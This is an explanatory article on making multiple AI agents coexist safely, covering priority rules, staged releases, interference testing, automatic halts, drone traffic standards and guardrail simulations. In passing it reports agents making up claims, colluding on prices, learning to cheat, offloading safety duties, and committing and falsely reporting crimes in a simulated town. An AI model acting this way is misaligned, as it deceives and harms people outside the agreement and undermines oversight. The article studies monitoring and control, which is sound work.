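BFU listed the Russian crew's descent against TCAS advice and the controller's late order as immediate causes. It also blamed the rules from ICAO (the United Nations agency for civil aviation), national authorities, manufacturers and airlines, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that American rules clearly put TCAS first, while ICAO's did not cover a disagreement between TCAS and a controller. The danger of this gap was known before Überlingen, because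 two Japanese airliners had nearly collided seventeen months earlier after a controller gave one of them an order that conflicted with TCAS.

International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse its advice when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. Putting TCAS first makes sense because it reacts within seconds and coordinates both aircraft, while a controller may not know what TCAS has advised.

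### Choosing who gives way

A fixed ranking like the one in aviation is fast and needs no discussion. Paliskara and colleagues tested one with four agents that each wanted a software change merged before a deadline that didn't leave time for every change. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. In a smaller set of runs, the agents also knew the release manager's order of priority, and a lead agent dropped the last change at the start. Teams using either model then reached 97%, above the coordinators' 92% and 93%. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the ranking but no lead agent.

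Rankings fail when agents follow different rankings, as the two crews did, or when nobody foresaw a conflict. They can also be too blunt. If cash always outranks stock, the cash agent may cancel an order for the retailer's best-selling coat to avoid going £1 over the limit.

If each agent has its own budget, the agents don't need to agree on every payment. As long as the budgets add up to no more than the money available, the agents can't overspend together. Suppose the retailer has £230,000 in the bank and must keep £200,000, so it gives the reordering agent and the refunds agent £15,000 each. The £200,000 is safe, but the reordering agent can't pay a £20,000 deposit even in a week with no refunds. If the agents may borrow from each other, the retailer again needs a rule for who goes first. Some things also can't be divided, such as the price of a coat or the language of a program.

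Negotiation can use information that only the agents have, such as that a supplier will wait until Tuesday for its deposit. But the agents have to read each other's messages before they act. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' simulations, agents arranged group meals and trips. In at least 94% of completed team runs, one user's special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in front of it when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. The researchers then repeated runs in which Claude teams had failed. When the agent couldn't order until it had read its messages, 73% of the repeated Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. When only a lead agent could place the order, 47% honoured it, so a lead doesn't help much if it too acts before it reads.

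Agents may also make things up when they negotiate. An automatic judge found unsupported claims about a person in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. Even an agreement reached easily can hurt people outside it, as when pricing agents agree to keep prices high. Jones found that group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably make teams behave as safely as single agents, because agents tended to leave problems to one another. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and publishing a document of safety requirements both worked.

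When goals can't be met together, agents can properly settle the conflict only by referring it to a person, because the owner has to decide what to give up. But people are slow, and at Überlingen the planes collided 36 seconds after the crew heard opposite orders. A person may also be busy or know less than the agents do. Agents also have to recognise a conflict before they can refer it, and those in Anthropic's experiment first mistook theirs for sabotage.

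The plan also has to specify what happens while the agents wait for an answer. If the reordering agent may not order anything in the meantime, the cash agent's goal takes priority whenever the person is slow to reply. The default therefore acts as a ranking of the two goals, and the owner should choose it as deliberately as an explicit ranking.

The retailer can combine these remedies. Before launch, the owner makes the impossible targets achievable by allowing £1.08 million of stock and asking for 95% availability. The £200,000 minimum bank balance takes priority over every other goal, and each agent has a budget for ordinary payments. Any other conflict goes to the finance clerk, and until the clerk answers, neither agent may cancel an existing order or pay a new deposit.

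To test the rules, the retailer can have two simulated managers give the reordering agent opposite instructions, one to double an order of coats and the other to cancel it. In half the runs, doubling the order would take the bank balance below £200,000, so the agent should refuse to double it. In the other half, there is enough money and the ranking doesn't apply, so the agent should leave the order unchanged and ask the clerk. The retailer should also vary which manager speaks last, because an agent that obeys the latest message would otherwise pass some runs by luck.

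## Releasing agents in stages and measuring interference in use

A simulated warehouse can't reproduce everything that real customers, suppliers and rivals do, so after the joint runs a careful owner starts with a pilot, in which a few agents do real work while people watch. If nothing goes wrong, the owner may be tempted to release all the others at once.

### What a quiet pilot can rule out

Suppose a company runs ten agents together for 200 hours without an incident. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the pilot covers 45 × 200 = 9,000 pair-hours. If each pair has incidents at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T pair-hours is

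e^(−rT)

The chance of seeing no incidents in T pair-hours falls to 5% when rT is about 3, where r is the true incident rate. By the resulting "rule of three", the true rate could still be as high as 3/T, at 95% confidence, after T pair-hours without an incident. Here that limit is one incident per 3,000 pair-hours.

With ten agents, that rate would mean an incident about every three days. But 200 agents form 19,900 pairs, so the same rate would mean more than six incidents an hour, and the pilot can't rule that out.

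The calculation assumes that all pairs are alike. If the other 190 agents share less with one another than the first ten did, six an hour is too high, and the company should count only the pairs that its interaction map connects. If they all draw on one budget, six an hour may be too low. The calculation also covers only incidents between two agents. Ten agents form 120 groups of three, and 200 form about 1.3 million. For incidents that need three agents, the same pilot therefore does not rule out a rate of about 160 an hour.

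Growing in steps helps a great deal. If the company goes from ten agents to 20, the upper limit from the pilot works out to one incident every 16 hours, which people can probably handle. Another 200 hours without an incident at 20 agents would give about the same limit for 40. The company could keep doubling until it reached 160 agents, then run those for 200 hours before releasing the last 40. The five stages would take about six weeks.

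Small pilots also miss problems that appear only when a shared resource is nearly full. The fictional retailer's finance clerk can handle 60 approvals a day, and the agents will send 70 at full deployment. In a pilot on a tenth of the products, they send seven, so no queue forms. If the retailer also limits the clerk to six pilot approvals a day, the backlog starts on the first day.

### Upgrading agents singly and in groups

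Incident counts don't capture interference that merely slows agents down, so an owner needs a comparison to measure it. Technology companies normally use an A/B test, which gives a change to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. This works only if each user's behaviour is unaffected by which version other users have. Statisticians call this condition the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), and it is close to the assumption of non-interference. If upgraded agents clog a queue that all the agents use, both groups slow down and the comparison doesn't show the damage.

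Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Network Effects*, describe a way to test SUTVA itself, which they tried on LinkedIn, the professional social network:

1. Divide the users into clusters of equal size, keeping people who are connected together where possible.
2. Assign each cluster at random to one of two experiments.
3. In one experiment, choose individual users at random to receive the change. In the other, choose whole clusters.
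4. Estimate the effect of the change in each experiment and compare the estimates.

If users don't affect one another, the estimates should differ only by chance. Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, illustrate what happens otherwise with a simple model:

Y_i = α + βZ_i + γρ_i + ε_i

Here Y_i is user i's result and α is the result when no one has the change. Z_i is 1 if the user has the change and 0 if not, ρ_i is the share of the user's connections that have it, and ε_i is noise. The direct effect is β and the spillover is γ, so giving the change to everyone has a total effect of β + γ. Choosing individual users to receive the change gives an estimate close to β. Choosing whole clusters gives about β + γρ_C, where ρ_C is the average share of a user's connections inside the same cluster.

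The same test works for agents. Imagine a company with 2,000 coding agents in 200 teams of ten. An upgrade lets an agent finish four more tasks a week (β = 4), but upgraded agents also run more checks on shared machines. This reduces every agent's output by six tasks a week once all its neighbours, the agents it shares machines with, have the upgrade (γ = −6). On average, 80% of an agent's neighbours are in its own team.

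Upgrading agents individually shows a gain of 4 tasks a week per agent, while upgrading whole teams shows a change of 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −0.8. If the standard errors of these estimates are 0.5 and 1.5, the standard error of their difference is about 1.6, and a gap of 4.8 would arise by chance only about once in 400 tests. Dividing the gap by 0.8 gives the full spillover of −6, so if every agent had the upgrade, each would complete two fewer tasks a week, even though an ordinary A/B test would have supported upgrading.

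LinkedIn's own results are less clear. Saveski and colleagues tested two changes to the order of posts in users' feeds. The first experiment covered 20% of users for two weeks and found no significant interference. The second covered 36% for four weeks. On a disguised scale, the change increased use of the feed by 0.21 when they chose users individually and by 0.54 when they chose clusters of users. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it was below the threshold only when they measured each user's change since before the experiment. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues report the same p-value but give a different month and number of clusters. The two papers probably describe the same result, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

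Another limitation was that only about 21% of connections fell inside the second experiment's 10,000 clusters, so the comparison would have missed most of any spillover. In simulations by Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, when clusters contained 5% of a user's connections, the test detected a spillover as large as the direct effect about 75% of the time. When clusters contained 40%, it almost always detected a spillover one-fifth the size of the direct effect.

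A company can often separate agents into clusters much better, because it decides which of them share a repository or a queue and can base the clusters on its existing interaction map. If all the agents share one budget, though, no set of clusters can separate them, and two matching estimates would not show whether the agents interfere with each other.

According to *Network experimentation at scale* (2020), clustering can add so much noise that the reduction in bias no longer matters. The paper describes a system that by default runs experiments with and without clustering side by side, so the experimenter can see afterwards whether clustering helped. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues, 2019) uses smaller clusters, each consisting of one person and their direct connections. This makes the test sensitive and practical enough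 to run dozens of times a year. For agents, a cluster could be one agent and the agents it shares a resource with.

A staged release can also reveal interference. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) proposes using the growing share of users who have a change to detect interference, without knowing in advance how the interference works. In the example above, agents without the upgrade would lose 0.3 tasks a week when 5% of agents had it and three tasks a week when half did. Those agents haven't changed, so their decline suggests interference. A busy month could also cause the decline, so the company should keep a few teams on separate machines for comparison.

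### How large the error can be

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) provides a better measurement of interference, from an experiment in which the rental platform Airbnb raised the fees it charged hosts. The experiment randomized individual listings in a quarter of the clusters and whole clusters in the rest. Randomizing by listing gave an estimated loss of 0.345 bookings per listing. Randomizing by cluster reduced the estimated loss by 19.76%, to about 0.277.

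Competition between listings probably explains the difference. A guest put off by one listing's higher price may book another whose fee hasn't changed, so the comparison counts the same guest as a loss for the higher-fee listings and a gain for the others. Once every host pays the higher fee, that guest has fewer cheap alternatives. The true error could be larger than 20%, because clustering doesn't remove all the interference. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary marketplace tests overstated effects by up to 100%.

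The ordinary A/B test exaggerated the effect on Airbnb but apparently understated it on LinkedIn, so an owner can't correct such a test by adding or subtracting a standard percentage.

### Switching the whole system back and forth

The retailer's four agents form a single cluster, so it can't randomise between clusters. It can instead use a switchback test, which Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, define as repeatedly turning a change on and off for a whole system. The method dates to at least the 1930s, when researchers alternated the diets of dairy cows. Online marketplaces now use it because everyone in the market experiences the same version at the same time.

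The retailer could test whether hourly price changes spoil the reordering agent's forecasts by randomly assigning each two-week block to hourly pricing or fixed prices. It would then compare the share of products in stock under each.

Carryover distorts results from the first days of a block, because the shelves still hold stock that the agent ordered under the previous arrangement. Hu and Wager give an example from ride-hailing, where one program sends the nearest driver and another keeps drivers free for places that will soon need them. The simpler program looks unusually good when it takes over because it starts with well-placed drivers, and the other looks unusually bad when it returns because it starts with badly placed ones.

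Their remedy is to discard the data from just after each switch. They assume that a past action's effect fades at least as fast as

e^(−d/t)

where d is the time since the action and t is the system's mixing time. If t is two days for the retailer's stock, about 5% of the effect remains after six days. The retailer would discard six days of each block and keep eight. This looks wasteful, but a test that keeps everything may have to run about eight times as long to halve its error. With discarding, slightly more than four times as long is enough.

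The retailer won't know t in advance. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives a method for finding how long carryover lasts from a series of switchback tests. It notes that these tests give imprecise estimates, because precision depends on the number of blocks. Six months gives the retailer only 13. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) notes that other simultaneous changes can distort the result, so the retailer shouldn't release a new refunds agent during the test.

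Some effects don't fade. If the pricing agent learns to keep prices high alongside a rival's agent, or agents learn to cheat from one another's records, the behaviour may continue after the switch. It would then be present in both halves of the comparison, and the test could show no difference. Hu and Wager assume there are no such effects, so an owner who suspects them should compare clusters instead, or start each block with fresh agents and clean records.

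### Warning signs and automatic halts

These tests end, but agents, customers and rivals keep changing. Each coexistence assumption therefore needs a warning sign, which Assumption-Based Planning would have the owner choose while writing the plan. The retailer might use these:

| Assumption | Warning sign | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reordering agent forecasts well while prices change | Fewer than 93% of products are in stock for two days, with every price inside its limit | Prices stay fixed until an engineer has looked | Some profit lost to outdated prices |
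| "Available" means fit to sell | A daily check of 20 returned items finds a damaged one marked "available" | New returns wait for a person to inspect them | Good coats sit in the warehouse |
| The cash and reordering agents' goals are compatible | One agent reverses the other's action twice | Neither may place or cancel an order until the clerk decides | Some shelves may be empty by Monday |
| The pricing agent still competes | Prices stay up for four weeks after wholesale costs fall | A person reviews the prices, with no halt | An hour of someone's time |

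If the retailer checked five signs every hour and each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would get more than one false alarm a day, and staff would probably start ignoring the alarms. Requiring a sign to appear in two consecutive hours would cut this to about one false alarm in twelve weeks if the errors were unrelated from hour to hour, but they are often related because one busy afternoon can affect several readings. The rule also delays the response to a real problem by an hour.

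Whether a halt is worth its false alarms depends on the stakes. If a false halt costs £500 and a justified one prevents £10,000 of damage, halting saves money on average when the chance of a real problem is above about 5%. If the warning is about goods that the retailer can easily return, it may be better to tell someone than to halt.

A limit on the rate of change helps even before anyone notices a problem. If the reordering agent may increase its order for a product by at most 50% a day, a feedback loop needs at least six days to multiply the order tenfold, which gives people time to find the cause. The drawback is that when a coat really does become popular overnight, its shelf stays empty for longer. Europe's rules for trading programs similarly require firms to set limits before a release.

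Other agents respond to halts as they do to other actions. In the 2010 crash, trading firms paused separately, and their combined pauses left too few buyers for individual shares.

The retailer should therefore trigger every halt during a joint run and watch the other three agents. It should also test the restart, because if the reordering agent has saved up 30 orders during a halt, it may try to pay all the deposits in the first minute.

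### How drone operators test together

The retailer can stop only its own agents, not a rival's. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures between organisations are outside any one organisation's control. Rival drone companies in Dallas, Texas, have a working arrangement for dealing with this problem.

Each drone operator uses a service supplier, whose software exchanges planned flights with the other suppliers' software. If two plans conflict, the software changes one before the drones meet. The shared rules come from the *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21, 2022), published by the standards body ASTM. The standard also covers how suppliers find one another, how auditing works and what happens when a supplier's system fails.

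Suppliers still have to show that they follow the standard. NASA developed early tests that compared each supplier's software with a specification, with "varying degrees of success". According to the Linux Foundation, manual joint tests were expensive, and a participant had to repeat them after every change. With 17 participants, one company's update could require 16 new tests with the others. The foundation hosts InterUSS, an open-source project with an automated test suite that suppliers can run continuously.

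The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried the standard with six suppliers between July 2022 and April 2023. Its *UFT Final Report* concludes that automated testing checked the suppliers' software effectively. The FAA later authorised two companies, Zipline and Wing, to make deliveries in the same airspace, with the industry managing the traffic under FAA oversight. According to CANSO, an association of air traffic organisations, the arrangement has grown from four service providers to about 15 companies and 5,000 flights a day.

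The number of flights alone is weak evidence of safety. Unmanned Airspace reports that Wing and another company, Flytrex, made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace in January and February 2026. Even if none led to a collision, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the collision rate at about one in 2,700 deliveries. At 5,000 similar flights a day, that rate would mean nearly two collisions a day. The true rate is presumably far lower, but the evidence for that comes from the exchange of flight plans and the tests of the software.

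The arrangement handles shared meaning and non-interference better than it handles priorities. Even when two programs identify exactly the same point where their flights would cross, they still need a rule for which flight moves. ASTM is revising the standard, and *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists priority, pre-emption, negotiation and fairness among the topics.

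Other industries may find this model hard to copy. Drone operators all want to avoid collisions, they can describe a flight precisely in space and time, and a regulator can refuse permission to fly. Sellers in an online marketplace have fewer interests in common. If they tested their pricing agents together, they could also learn one another's strategies, which would make collusion easier. A marketplace could instead run the tests itself and tell each seller only whether its own agent passed.

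### Refusing an action where agents meet

A test suite detects programs that break the rules but doesn't prevent the next violation. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested a stricter approach in which a conventional program checks each action before it affects another agent. They ran 79 simulations of a town with ten agents, all using the same Grok model. The agents had 39 tools, four of which let them punch, intimidate, steal or set fire to buildings. One agent was instructed to create conflict.

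The researchers' system, CoordX, records every action as a signed entry and can refuse entries that break agreed rules. No crime happened in any of the eight runs where one honest operator refused the four tools, although agents tried 124 times. Signing actions without refusing any made no meaningful difference.

Punishment worked much less well. With signed records as proof, 92% of reports led to a sanction, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. But the typical offender committed another crime one simulated hour after a sanction. The agent instructed to create conflict received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending.

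The last experiment divided the agents among three organisations, one of which could run the checks for everyone. When that organisation was honest, its central check stopped every crime, as CoordX did. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. With CoordX, each organisation checked the others' actions for itself, and the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

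Two of the three researchers designed the CoordX protocol, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it, so they have an interest in its success. But they registered their plans in advance and published their code and data. The zeros are less surprising than they look, because an agent can't commit a crime with a tool that a program always stops it from using. These results show that the software worked in a setting where the agents had no means of attacking it.

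Blocking one action can also push agents towards another. In one run that limited actions instead of banning them completely, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and began punching. The rules didn't cover harmful messages, and the researchers didn't measure what honest agents would lose under stricter rules.

For agents with one owner, a central check is simpler, and these experiments give no reason to prefer CoordX. But if the marketplace's operator also sells there, it could favour its own agent, so sellers would want a record that each of them can verify. Sellers can't count on their agents to deal with a dishonest operator. In the simulation, agents filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, though no complaint had succeeded, and they never proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents.

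### What simulation adds to a staged release

Simulation lets an owner test events that would be too dangerous to cause in a live system, such as every supplier failing at once. It can also help the owner choose a live test. *Limiting bias from test-control interference in online marketplace experiments* used a simulated market built on Airbnb listings to compare ways of measuring interference before researchers measured it on the real platform.

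But the people who build a simulation decide much of what happens in it. In the first trial runs of the CoordX town, every agent died from lack of energy, so the researchers added paid work. They later set the reward for crime at the lowest of three levels that produced at least ten crimes a day. The amount of crime in the town is therefore not evidence of how often real agents would cause harm. A single rule change, letting agents report crimes from anywhere instead of only at the police station, raised the share of crimes reported under the signed-record system from 4% to 33%.

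Runs with identical rules could also differ widely. In three runs of the first experiment without any enforcement, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33. An owner who ran the simulation only once could have seen no crimes and concluded that the agents were harmless.

Using language models as stand-ins for customers adds another uncertainty. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) argues that such tests give the right answer only if the models respond as people would. Past data can show that this assumption is false but can't confirm it. No past data exist for a truly new change, so the simulation is least reliable for the changes where an owner needs it most. The framework also assumes that simulated users don't interfere with each other, so it can't yet help measure interference.

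A staged release lets the owner check the simulation. Before each stage, the retailer can write down what the simulation predicts, such as "with hourly pricing on a quarter of products, 95% to 97% of those products will be in stock". If the live figure is 91%, the retailer should stop expanding the release, even if 91% would be good enough for customers, because its prediction for the next stage comes from the same simulation.
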